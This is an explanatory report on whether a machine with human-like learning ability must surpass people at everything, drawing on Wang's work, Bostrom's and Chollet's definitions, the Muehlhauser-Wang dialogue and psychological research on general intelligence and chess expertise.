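# Does Human-Level, Human-Like AI Have to Be Superhuman at Everything?

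## What would it mean for a machine to match people, or to surpass them at everything?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make computers do what people do with their minds. For much of its history, the field produced programs that each did one kind of job, such as playing chess or recognising faces. But some researchers have aimed to build a machine that could learn, reason and plan across as many subjects as a person can. They usually call such a machine artificial general intelligence (AGI), and describe it as human-level if its abilities match people's.

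Many forecasts also predict that a machine that thinks as people do, and as well as they do, will outperform them in every domain (a class of problems such as chess, translation or surgery). The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008) that once computers reach an intelligence comparable to ours, "they will necessarily soar past it". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is more cautious in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He hypothesizes that a computer with human-level learning abilities would generally surpass human intelligence, because computers have technological advantages that brains lack.

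Wang, Liu and Dougherty (2018), in *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity*, expect that engineers can build a machine that follows the same laws of thought as the human mind, but that it will not be smarter than a human on all tasks. This view combines two claims that need separate arguments: that human-level thinking does not imply superiority in every domain, and that such superiority is unlikely. A person can accept the first and reject the second. For example, owning a car does not imply holding a driving licence, but most car owners hold one.

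### Behaving, solving and thinking like a person

Wang, Liu and Dougherty say people use the word "AI" for at least three different things. Some mean a computer that behaves exactly like a human mind. The best-known example is a machine that passes the test proposed by the mathematician Alan Turing, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with it and cannot tell it from a person. Others mean a computer that solves certain problems that only people could once solve, which covers chess programs and most of what AI textbooks describe. Wang and his co-authors mean a computer with the same cognitive functions as the human mind, one that learns, reasons, remembers and plans. Such a machine is human-like in the sense relevant to the inference, whatever it does with those functions.

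A machine can solve problems without thinking like a person. A pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic but has no general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports that Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) agree about the calculator, even though they answer yes to the question in their title, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* Wang, Liu and Dougherty add that a purpose-made program often does better than a general one on a single concrete problem.

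A machine could have human cognitive functions and still not behave like a human, because output depends on input as well as on mechanism. Even two very similar mathematical functions can return very different values when given different enough numbers. For a mind, the input is experience, which includes everything it has taken in and practised, through its own senses and actions or from records. A machine without a human body or a human life will have had different experience, so it will do different things.

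Wang and his co-authors see two obstacles to giving a machine human experience. First, its light sensors would have to match the human eye in sensitivity, resolution and response time. That would require human vision specifically, though fish and birds see well without it. Second, much of what people know comes from other people treating them as people, and engineers cannot arrange that for a machine because many people will have no reason to cooperate. Wang and his co-authors concede that if a whole society did cooperate, a machine that behaves like a person would be possible, though they would rather call it "Artificial Human Intelligence".

 

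The argument shows that a machine could work like a person without behaving like one, but not that it would be less capable. Unusual experience could leave it worse than people at some things, or better than them at everything.

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) draw a similar distinction in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They call a machine outwardly familiar if it acts like us, and inwardly familiar if it does so through the same underlying mechanisms. Today's chatbots may be only outwardly familiar. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that he still updates, lists ChatGPT as an attempt to copy human behaviour and the Go program AlphaGo as an attempt to copy human capability. If he is right, the record of such systems is only indirect evidence about a machine that shares our cognitive functions.

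### Learning ability and skill

Skill is how well a system performs in one domain at one time. Learning ability is how fast it gains skill from a given amount of experience. An adult who grew up in Helsinki speaks better Finnish than a gifted foreigner in the second week of lessons, but the foreigner may still learn faster.

Researchers disagree about whether "intelligence" should mean skill or the ability to learn. Wang, Liu and Dougherty use it for learning ability, which they measure by how fast a system's problem-solving score rises. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) also puts the speed and efficiency of acquiring new skills ahead of any checklist of skills. Chen and colleagues lean toward skill. In a passage quoted in a reader's comment on the Daily Nous report, they point out that a chess master who needed ten years to learn plays just as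 well as one who needed a single year. That is true, but their equal skill at chess doesn't show how the two would fare at a new game.

The inference often moves from a premise about learning ability, such as Bengio's, to a conclusion about skill, such as "better in every domain." But skill also depends on experience and on priors, the knowledge and assumptions that evolution or an engineer builds into a system before it has any experience. Equally able learners can therefore end up with unequal skills.

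Two ideas from psychology help show how far matching people is from surpassing them at everything. Transfer is improvement in one task that comes from practising another. It is called near transfer if the tasks are alike and far transfer if they are not. Strong far transfer would let a good learner carry skill from domain to domain without starting afresh. The general factor, or g, is a statistical factor that captures how far scores on different mental tests rise and fall together. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against taking a high g-type score as a sign that a machine can carry skill across domains in this way. Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, but those tests reveal wider abilities, if at all, only in humans.

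"Human-level" means matching people in ability, but the term means little unless we specify which ability and which people. Being human-like is a separate matter. A calculator is far above human level at arithmetic but not human-like at all, and a human-like machine could be very bad at tennis. Usage in the literature is loose. When Wang, Liu and Dougherty write that a system has reached "human-level", they mean that it is human-like, in that its general mechanisms resemble those of the human mind.

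### Which people, and how to add up the scores

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that a claim to match "a human" has no fixed reference point, because humans vary with upbringing, schooling and tools. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly finds that performance-based definitions of AGI don't specify the set of tasks, how to combine scores or what counts as success, so whoever claims to have reached AGI can choose all three.

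A machine could be compared with a typical adult, the best expert in each field, or a whole institution. These standards are very far apart. For example, a machine with only a rough knowledge of anatomy could surpass the typical adult at surgery and still be far worse than an expert surgeon.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) define AGI as a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as one that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything. To illustrate the scale, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They fix the date because better tools make people more capable, which would otherwise keep raising the standard.

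A small example shows how much hangs on these choices. The scores are invented, out of 100.

| Task | Machine | Ana | Ben | Better of Ana and Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving algebra problems | 90 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Translating contracts | 85 | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Diagnosing engine faults | 70 | 65 | 60 | 65 |
| Repairing bicycles | 40 | 35 | 95 | 95 |
| Total | 285 | 240 | 245 | 300 |

The machine has all-domain superiority over Ana because it scores higher on every task. It has only aggregate superiority over Ben because its total is higher but he is much better with bicycles. When the machine is compared with the better person on each task, it has neither kind of superiority. It wins three of the four tasks, but its total is below their combined 300. Nobody in the table scores 300 alone, but Ana and Ben could do so by opening a workshop together and sharing out the jobs. This is one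 reason an institution is harder to beat than any of its members.

The total also depends on the weight given to each ability. If bicycle repair counts twice, Ben leads the machine by 340 to 325. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this problem can't be solved, because for any model that turns many abilities into one number, another model will be about as plausible and give a very different result.

All-domain superiority avoids the problem of weighting tasks, because a loss on any task rules it out, but it depends on how finely someone divides the tasks. Suppose half the contracts are in French, where the machine scores 95 and Ana 65, and half are in Welsh, where the machine scores 75 and Ana 95. The averages in the table stay the same, but the machine no longer beats Ana at everything. A long enough list of narrow tasks will make all-domain superiority very hard to achieve, so a fair test has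 to fix the list beforehand.

Some tasks also leave no room for superiority. For example, nobody can beat a perfect player at noughts and crosses. In *Superintelligent*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky allows for this by requiring a superintelligence to be either optimal or far better than all humans in each cognitive domain. The same allowance is sensible when defining superiority in all domains.

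Wang, Liu and Dougherty expect machines to exceed people "in total score, although not on every task". The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy similarly argues in *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) that a single system combining the abilities of existing programs would on average outperform any one person, but perhaps not humanity taken as a single agent. Both views allow for what researchers often call jaggedness, where a system is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Genewein and colleagues expect even the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks, because current models already are.

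### Bostrom's definition of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote it, a superintelligence is an intellect whose thinking "greatly exceeds" that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". *AI as IA* (2025) quotes the surrounding passage, where Bostrom calls the definition tentative and leaves open how anyone would build such an intellect and whether it would be conscious.

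This definition of superintelligence is close to all-domain superiority but not the same. Because of the word "greatly", a machine slightly better than people at everything would not qualify. Because of "virtually all" and "of interest", a superintelligence could be worse than people at a few things, or at things nobody cares about.

The 2014 wording also doesn't specify which humans to compare against. Bostrom's earlier definition, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), required an intellect much smarter than "the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and do worse than a single brain at some tasks. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. He also described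 a "weak superintelligence", with about the same abilities as a human brain but much faster. Whether such a machine outperforms people at everything depends on whether speed counts as part of performance.

None of these thresholds marks the point where AI becomes dangerous. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, notes that an AI need not surpass humans on every task to be a major threat. Surpassing them at strategy, persuasion and hacking could be enough.

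### What "implies" could mean

The claim that a machine with human-level thinking must surpass people in every domain can be read in at least three ways, and evidence for or against one reading may not apply to the others.

If human-level, human-like AI logically had to be superhuman at everything, no one could coherently describe a machine of this kind that was no better than people at some task. Yampolskiy describes one. A company announces a human-level AI, a customer asks it to multiply 317 by 913, and it fails. The makers explain that most people would fail too. The product would be strange, but the description contains no contradiction, so it refutes the logical claim without any experiment. Yampolskiy does equate AGI with superintelligence, but he defines AGI as a system that can learn anything any agent can learn. He denies that humans are general in that sense, so his AGI is not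 the human-level machine in question.

The claim could instead be that digital hardware would cause a machine with human learning ability to surpass people. Kurzweil makes this causal claim, although his word "necessarily" makes it sound like a logical one. He argues that a person who learns French cannot download it to a friend, whereas a machine could share what it learned with billions of others. Bengio likewise cites the speed at which computers read and the ability of many copies of one system to learn separately and then combine what they learned. Testing this claim requires finding out whether speed, copying and memory raise skill in every domain or only in some. The French example doesn't settle this, because copying spreads a skill that one machine already has and doesn't explain how that machine came to write better French than the best French novelists. Bengio says "generally",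 which is weaker than "in every domain".

The third reading is a forecast that developers will probably build machines that surpass people in every domain, because they can keep improving a machine after it reaches human level. This may happen even if nothing in logic or hardware guarantees it. Bostrom argued in 1998 that superintelligence would soon follow human-level AI because the machines would help to build better machines, processors would get faster, and investment would increase. Trends, incentives and the record of earlier systems can make such a forecast more or less probable. A forecast also needs a date and a named comparison group, or no result could count against it. Bostrom gave a date when he argued for superintelligence by 2033, and in a 2008 postscript he put the probability below 50%.

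## How can two minds learn equally well and differ in skill?

In *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity*, Wang, Liu and Dougherty assume, for the sake of discussion, that how well a system handles every kind of problem can be added up into a score at time t, S(t). They admit that such a measure would be hard to define accurately. They separate the score, which represents skill across all domains, from the rate at which it rises, S′(t), which represents learning ability, and they think "intelligence" should mean the rate. For example, a system that climbs steadily from 500 points to 560 over a year ends with a score of 560 and a rate of 60 points a year.

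They find some support in the intelligence quotient (IQ). The original IQ was a person's "mental age", which came from a test score, divided by the person's real age and multiplied by 100. A child of eight who scored like a typical ten-year-old got 125, having learned in eight years what usually takes ten. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that one test can reveal how fast people learn because babies start life with similar abilities. The child who can do more at eight has therefore probably learned faster. Machines have no common starting point. An engineer can ship a program that scores very well on its first day and never improves, so its score and age don't show how fast it learns.

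Modern IQ tests rank people against others of the same age instead of dividing by age, so they still hold the time for learning constant. But two eight-year-olds may have had very different schooling, so even among people, a test score reflects both learning speed and opportunity to learn.

### Four ways for a score to change

Wang, Liu and Dougherty draw four curves for S(t). A B-type (blue) system, such as a traditional computer program, never improves, so S′(t) is zero. A P-type (pink) system, which is how they classify most machine-learning algorithms, improves towards a ceiling, and its rate of improvement falls towards zero as it gets close. A G-type (green) system, the kind they are trying to build, improves at a constant rate and has no ceiling. In an R-type (red) system, the score and its rate of improvement both grow exponentially. This would be a runaway superintelligence, which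 they include only as a conceptual possibility because they have seen no convincing evidence that anyone could build one.

The table gives each type an invented formula, with t in years.

| Type | Score S(t) | Year 1 | Year 20 | Year 60 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (constant) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| P (levels off) | 100 × (1 − 2^(−t/5)) | 13 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| G (steady growth) | 2t | 2 | 40 | 120 | 200 |
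| R (exponential growth) | 2^(t/10) | 1 | 4 | 64 | 1,024 |

Each type leads in one of the four years. Someone who tested all the systems in year 20 would pick the P-type as the most capable, without knowing that two of the others would later overtake it. The hardest part of the argument to dispute is that a system's score at one moment and its rate of learning can't be inferred from each other.

Using S′(t) to measure intelligence is harder to justify. Wang, Liu and Dougherty rank the types by learning ability, from lowest to highest, as B, P, G, R. In the table, that order holds only in the long run. In year 1 the P-type gains about 12 points a year, the G-type gains 2, and the R-type gains less than a tenth of a point. If S′(t) measures intelligence, the P-type is the most intelligent of the four in year 1.

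### What a machine starts with and what it picks up

Wang and his co-authors divide a G-type system into two levels. The meta-level contains its mechanisms for learning and reasoning, which are mostly built in and barely change with experience. The object-level contains its beliefs and skills, which the system mostly acquires. Children raised in Osaka and Leeds have much the same meta-level but speak different languages. In people, evolution shaped the meta-level over the history of the species, and an individual can adjust it only slowly and in limited ways.

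In their sense, a human-level machine matches people at the meta-level, but its skills may overlap with human skills a lot or hardly at all. Wang (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence*, proposed building a general-purpose child and letting it grow into a special-purpose adult. The designer makes no assumptions about the domain, but if all the system's experience comes from one domain, its beliefs and goals will fit that domain.

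In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Wang states the same idea in symbols. Let P be everything a system has ever perceived, A everything it has ever done, and F the mechanism that turns P into A, so that A = F(P). A computer C resembles a human H in the way that matters to Wang if F_C ≈ F_H, even if P_C and P_H are very different. It matters that P is the whole history and not just the current problem. If a pilot and a pastry cook whose brains work in the same way read the same question about butter, the cook will probably give the better answer.

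*Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity* attributes a machine like this doing worse than people at some problems to its sensors, actuators and experience. Actuators are the parts a system acts with, such as arms, wheels or a loudspeaker. The paper covers this in half a sentence without examples, so the ones here are this report's. A machine that can't smell won't notice that milk has gone sour, however fast it learns. A machine without hands couldn't knead dough, and even with hands it would make poor bread until it had practised.

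Wang adds another reason in his 2022 report. A designer who improves a system on some tasks may make it worse on others, for instance by giving one sensory channel a bigger share of the system's processing. Wang says the resulting versions have different "personalities", each suited to a different environment, but roughly equal intelligence. Even machines with the same sensors and history would then differ in skill.

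### Learning with too little knowledge and too little time

Wang expects experience to matter so much because he defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its surroundings despite having "insufficient knowledge and resources" for the problems it meets. A system has sufficient knowledge if it knows a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and sufficient resources if it has the time and memory to run it. A pocket calculator meets both conditions when it multiplies, but a person choosing a career meets neither.

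Wang breaks the condition into three parts. The system is finite, so its speed and memory are roughly fixed over any given period. It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and a late answer may be worthless. It is also open, meaning that nobody restricts what it may be told or asked, even if new information contradicts what it believes. Such a system can't check every possibility or be sure that the future will resemble the past, so it can only make the best use of the experience it has.

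Wang contrasts intelligence with instinct, which he defines as a fixed ability. In a world that hardly changes, instinct is usually simpler and more efficient. In a completely unpredictable world, neither works. Intelligence is useful only where things change, but not too quickly or radically. He also says that adaptation is an attempt that need not succeed. A system that adjusts sensibly to its past and then meets a very different future still counts as intelligent, even if the adjustment makes things worse. S′(t) fits this view badly as a measure, because such a system's score would be falling.

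The Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), an open-source program by Wang's team, applies the definition. It stores beliefs such as "birds can fly" and attaches two numbers to each. Frequency is the share of the evidence so far that supports the belief. Confidence is the amount of evidence so far divided by the total after a fixed amount more arrives. If that fixed amount is one observation, ten observations give a confidence of 10/11, or about 0.91. Confidence approaches 1 as evidence grows but never reaches it, so NARS can revise any belief.

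Suppose two identical copies of NARS each watch ten birds. The first is in a wood and sees nine of them fly. The second is on an Antarctic beach, where nine of the birds are penguins, and sees one fly. Each copy forms a belief about whether birds can fly. The confidence is 0.91 in both, but the frequency is 0.9 in the first copy and 0.1 in the second. The two copies learn equally well, but when they guess whether a new bird can fly, the first will do better in woods and the second on beaches.

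The shortage of time adds to the divergence. NARS works in small steps. In each step, it picks a concept, a task and a belief at random, favoring those with higher priority, draws one inference from them, and updates the priorities. Every step changes its memory, so it may process the same question differently the second time. Wang and his co-authors conclude that knowing the design of NARS isn't enough to predict accurately how it will handle a task, although they think people could still understand the system in principle.

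NARS shows that one mechanism can produce very different beliefs and skills. But NARS doesn't learn as well as a person, so it doesn't show how large the gaps would be in a machine that does. Wang, Liu and Dougherty themselves wrote in 2018 that AGI research was still far from its goal.

### Chollet's measure of intelligence

S′(t) measures points gained per unit of time, so a system that practises ten hours a day will tend to show a higher rate than an equally good learner that practises for one. In 2022 Wang described S′(t) as how the score changes with experience, which fits his argument better, but the formula still measures change over time. The AI researcher François Chollet includes experience in his own formula.

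Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks. In simplified form, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the full measure weights each task by its value and averages the results. Chollet defines all the terms except skill through the length of computer programs. Take the shortest program that performs a task well enough. Priors are the share of the information in that program that the system contained before training. Experience is the relevant new information that it received during training, as a proportion of the same program. Repetition costs a fast learner nothing once it has absorbed the lesson, while a slow learner pays for every repeat it needs. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the program that someone would still have to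 work out after finding the simplest program that did perfectly in training. It is zero if the training solution already works in the test.

Suppose three systems each reach a skill of 80 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. Each system's learning score is its skill times the generalisation difficulty, divided by the sum of its priors and experience. The first had priors of 0.1 and needed experience of 0.4, so it scores 80 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4) = 80. The second had the same priors but needed experience of 0.7, so it scores 80 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.7) = 50. The third needed experience of only 0.1 because an engineer had given it priors of 0.7, so it also scores 50.

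Chollet complains that AI developers can "buy" skill with unlimited priors or unlimited training data. His example is OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. It had also learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

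He also explains why people readily infer intelligence from skill. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess that well can probably learn other things. A chess program may have got its skill in some other way.

Equally intelligent systems can differ in two further ways under this measure. The measure is an average over tasks, so one system could learn languages faster and the other geometry. Chollet also separates intelligence from what he calls potential, the highest skill a system could reach on a task after ideal training. Two systems might reach a competent standard equally efficiently but have very different room for improvement, a gap that more practice wouldn't close.

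Wang sees an overlap between Chollet's definition and his own, but he objects to ARC, the set of visual puzzles that Chollet designed to go with it. He says ARC suits NARS badly because it is entirely about vision. The objection extends to any test of learning ability, because every test has to use particular problems, and these favour whoever has the right senses or background. Wang accepts this and concludes that each test provides some evidence but none is conclusive.

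### Two equal learners

In this example with invented numbers, systems A and B learn equally well. In every domain, each reaches a skill of 100 × h ÷ (h + 1,000) after h hours of practice. Both have practised for 9,000 hours in total, but A spent all of them on X-rays.

| Domain | A's hours | A's skill | B's hours | B's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading X-rays | 9,000 | 90 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Playing chess | 0 | 0 | 4,000 | 80 |
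| Baking pastry | 0 | 0 | 4,000 | 80 |
| Total | 9,000 | 90 | 9,000 | 210 |

A is far better at reading X-rays, and B is far better at chess and pastry. B's total skill is also more than twice A's, even though they learn equally well, because a learner gains more from the early hours in a domain than from the later ones.

The example shows another problem with S′(t). If A now takes up chess, its first hour adds about 0.1 points, while another hour on X-rays would add only about 0.001. A's rate of improvement changes a hundredfold depending on which skill it practices, even though its learning ability stays the same.

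The table assumes that practice in one domain does nothing for the others. Suppose instead that transfer is strong, and an hour of practice in one domain counts as half an hour in each of the others. A then scores 90 for X-rays and about 82 for chess and pastry, while B scores about 83 for X-rays and 87 for each of the others. Each system still scores higher than the other in the same domains as before, but by much less. With complete transfer, where an hour of chess counts as an hour of pastry, both systems would score 90 at everything. The argument therefore requires only the weak assumption that transfer is incomplete. The actual size of the differences depends on how much transfer there is.

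### Does the argument make all-domain superiority unlikely?

The example of A and B is enough to show that human-level learning doesn't imply superiority in every domain, because two minds can, without contradiction, learn equally well while each is worse than the other at something. The example doesn't show how common such cases are.

A third system, C, follows the same learning formula but has practised for 99,000 hours in each of the three domains. It scores 99 in each, so it beats A and B in all three even though it learns no better than they do. A person practising eight hours every day would need more than a century to practise that much. A machine that never stopped would need about 34 years, and faster hardware or copying could shorten that.

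Wang's own model points to a similar conclusion. The score of a G-type system grows without an upper bound, so it will eventually pass any fixed human total. Wang also quotes his earlier statement that an AGI would have the "potential to solve any problem in any domain, given proper experience". If the machine never dies and can practise anything, then it is limited only by its access to bodies, senses and experience. For example, without hands and an oven, C would still score 99 for X-rays and 99 for chess, but it would score 0 for pastry.

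Three details weaken this reply to Wang, though none of them refutes it. S(t) is a total, so it can rise forever while some part of it does not change. A machine could keep gaining new skills and remain a mediocre baker. But if someone has it practise baking, and human bakers are not already at the limit of what is possible, it should eventually surpass them.

Memory is a more serious difficulty, because an intelligent system is finite by Wang's own definition, and a finite memory can't hold endless skills. *Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity* accounts for this by noting that extra computational resources can raise the score too. Unbounded growth therefore requires someone to keep adding hardware, which is possible for a machine but not yet for a brain.

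People also keep learning. If a machine and a surgeon improve at the same steady rate and the surgeon has a 20-year start, the machine stays 20 years behind until the surgeon retires. It then catches up with that surgeon, but the profession is harder to pass than a fixed human level, because surgery keeps improving as surgeons teach their successors.

To show that machines are unlikely to surpass people in every domain, Wang would have to show that some domains will stay partly closed to them. He, Liu and Dougherty write that machines "usually" fall short because of sensors, actuators or experience, but they give no reason to think the shortage will last. Some of it looks temporary, since a company can fit a better camera or a more dexterous hand. Experience that depends on other people's cooperation will be harder to supply. OpenAI Five is a reason not to rely on the general argument here.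 It learned inefficiently, but it could play Dota 2 for 45,000 years because its practice was simulated, and it beat the best human players. If machines do lag behind people, it will most likely be in domains where practice is slow or expensive, or where it needs a body.

### "Neither higher nor lower"

Wang, Liu and Dougherty expect a machine's meta-level capability to be "neither higher nor lower" than the human mind's, but its total score to be higher. They say these beliefs don't contradict each other. At first glance they seem right, since A and B learn equally well but have very different totals.

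But if learning ability is the same, the higher total must come from more practice, better priors or more hardware. Builders can keep increasing all of these, and the article doesn't explain why the advantage wouldn't extend to the last few domains. Its conclusion also blurs the distinction between learning ability and skill by placing the machine at roughly the same "level of competence" as human intelligence, which most readers would take to mean skill.

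The article also uses two standards for intelligence that can give different results. Suppose engineers double the memory and processors of a human-like machine, and it gains 120 points a year instead of 60. Its intelligence has doubled if measured by S′(t), but hasn't changed if judged by whether its mechanisms resemble those of the human mind. The claim "neither higher nor lower" is plausible only by the second standard. In his 2022 report, Wang treats efficient use of time and memory as part of what makes one version of NARS more intelligent than another. Extra hardware wouldn't improve efficiency, so counting efficiency keeps the claim plausible, but then S′(t) alone can't be the measure.

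### The exchange with Muehlhauser

Six years before that article, Wang had argued about these matters with Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the safety of AGI. They exchanged messages for two weeks in April 2012 (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012, *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*). Muehlhauser was defending *Intelligence explosion* (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012), a paper he had written with Anna Salamon. The paper claims that if people create human-level AI, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow.

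Wang said that a machine could follow the same principles as the human mind without having the same problem-solving capabilities as a typical human, because these also depend on its body, initial motivation and individual experience. Motivation belongs on the list because a system with no reason to cook won't practise cooking. Muehlhauser defined intelligence as the capacity to use resources efficiently to achieve one's goals, and AGI as a system that matches or exceeds humans in this capacity "in virtually all domains of interest".

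Defining an AGI as a machine at least as good as people at virtually everything closes most of the gap between human level and superiority in every domain, without any argument. A modest all-round improvement would then put the machine ahead. Under Wang's definition, a human-level machine can still be hopeless at any particular task.

Wang told Muehlhauser that "that kind of 'AGI' will never be built". In his next message he brought up AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI isn't intelligent by Wang's definition, because it never runs short of resources, and he thought most of Muehlhauser's conclusions were about systems of that type. Muehlhauser replied that his own definition covered both AIXI and Wang's kind of system, and asked whether Wang thought humans were very close to a natural ceiling on the ability to achieve goals. He also said he didn't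 want a "merely verbal" dispute, although theirs was largely verbal.

Part of the disagreement goes away if we replace "intelligence" with "skill" and "learning ability". Wang holds that a machine could share our learning mechanisms and still be worse than us at some tasks, and nothing Muehlhauser wrote rules that out. By 2018 Wang also expected machines to beat people in total score, so he accepted that they could become more capable than us overall. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* he calls it possible, "or even inevitable", that AI will become more intelligent than humans if intelligence means the set of problems a system can solve. He rejects that conclusion only if intelligence means a set of principles.

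The definitions are also closer than they look. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013), which Muehlhauser's institute published after changing its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, follows the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter in defining intelligence as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Chollet points out that this phrase combines skill ("achieve goals") with adaptation ("a wide range of environments"), since an agent that doesn't know its environment in advance has to learn. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang's 2019 article, accepts much of his definition but proposes giving task success a slightly larger role. That would be closer to how people use the word "intelligence" for animals and human experts.

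Muehlhauser's question was about a limit on how well any agent can achieve its goals, which would restrict machines however we define intelligence. Wang didn't answer it in the dialogue, and his remaining messages were about safety. In 2018 he and his co-authors conjectured that intelligence, by which they meant learning mechanisms, has an upper bound not much above the human level. They put no such bound on skill, which is what Muehlhauser had asked about.

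## What does research on human experts say about general ability and specialised skill?

People are the one well-studied case of minds that combine a general ability to learn with specialised skills, and psychologists have measured both for more than a century. Their results help show how much practice in one domain helps in another and how far a better learner pulls ahead, two questions that the example of two equal learners left open.

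### The general factor

The Association for Psychological Science (2017) said in a press release that almost all cognitive abilities are positively related, so people who reason well also tend to have large vocabularies. A correlation measures the strength of such a link. It is 1 if the two scores rise together along a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

In the early twentieth century the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out how to derive the general factor, g, from these correlations. Suppose a large group takes three tests. Vocabulary correlates 0.56 with arithmetic and 0.48 with visual puzzles, and arithmetic correlates 0.42 with puzzles. Assume that each score is a mixture of g and something specific to that test. A test's correlation with g is called its loading, and the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. The square of the vocabulary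 loading is therefore 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8. The same method gives 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for puzzles. Squaring a loading gives the share of the differences between people's scores on that test that g accounts for, here 64% for vocabulary, 49% for arithmetic and 36% for puzzles. With more tests the numbers rarely fit exactly, so a computer finds the loadings that fit best.

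This calculation doesn't show what g is. In the same press release, the Cambridge researcher Rogier Kievit says its meaning is "still very much up for debate". It could be a real property of brains that helps with every task. But the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that similar correlations can appear without any general ability if each test draws on a large sample of small, unrelated abilities and the samples overlap. Also, g describes differences between people, not how any one person thinks. If everyone had the same ability, people would be as clever as before, but the correlations would vanish and nobody could calculate g.

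Even when abilities share a general factor, one person can be better than another at some things and worse at others. According to Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), verbal and math scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, have a correlation of 0.72, almost as high as the correlation between the grip strength of people's two hands. But if the scores follow a bell curve, then in about a quarter of random pairs of students, one student has the higher verbal score and the other has the higher math score.

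The more tests there are, the less likely one person is to beat another on all of them. Suppose ten tests all correlate 0.5 with one another. If we pick two people at random, the chance that one of them beats the other on all ten is 2 in 11, or about 18%. With unrelated tests it would be 2 in 1,024, so g makes a big difference, but in about four pairs out of five, each person still wins at least one test. If a thousand people take the tests, the person with the highest g will typically come about eleventh on any one of them. Likewise, the best person at a particular skill may not have the highest g. Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, scored 135 on an IQ test, according to Astral Codex Ten. About one person in a hundred scores that high, and Kasparov could beat nearly all of them at chess.

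### Fluid and crystallised intelligence

In the 1940s the psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed splitting general intelligence into fluid and crystallised intelligence. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems, such as finding the missing shape in an unfamiliar pattern. Crystallised intelligence is the ability to use what one has already learned, such as vocabulary. The two correlate, but fluid intelligence tends to start declining in early adulthood, and crystallised intelligence much later.

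Cattell later explained the correlation by saying that people build crystallised intelligence by investing fluid intelligence in learning. How much they build depends on their fluid intelligence, but also on time, teaching and interest. Suppose two people have equal fluid intelligence, and one studies law while the other trains as a carpenter. Thirty years later, neither could do the other's job, even though both learned their own equally well.

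The distinction between fluid and crystallised intelligence is close to the one between learning ability and skill, but not identical. A test of fluid intelligence measures how well someone solves puzzles in an hour or so, not how fast their skill grows over ten years. Tests of crystallised intelligence mostly cover knowledge that everyone has had some chance to pick up. A lawyer might do well on a vocabulary test because she reads all day, while a carpenter's knowledge of wood wouldn't raise her score. So these tests understate how much adults' skills differ.

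### What chess masters remember

Psychologists have studied chess more closely than any other skill to find out what experts learn. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters didn't consider more moves than weaker players, but could rebuild a position almost perfectly after looking at it for five seconds.

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated the memory experiment with a master, a good club player and a beginner. Each player saw a board for five seconds and tried to recreate the position on an empty board. With middle-game positions of 24 to 26 pieces from real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. Chase and Simon then shuffled the pieces at random. The master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had with real positions.

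Masters' poor memory for the shuffled boards suggests that their general memory is not exceptional. Chase and Simon concluded that masters have the same limited short-term memory as everyone else but fill it with "chunks", familiar groups of pieces that they recognise as a whole. Someone who can hold about five chunks of four or five pieces each can remember more than 20 pieces, while a beginner who has to remember each piece separately will manage four or five. The timing of the players' moves fitted this idea, because they put down several pieces in quick succession and then paused for two seconds or more before the next group.

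In a further test with nine positions from a book of chess puzzles, the master placed 83% of the pieces correctly in the four he recognised and 79% in the other five, so he wasn't just remembering famous games.

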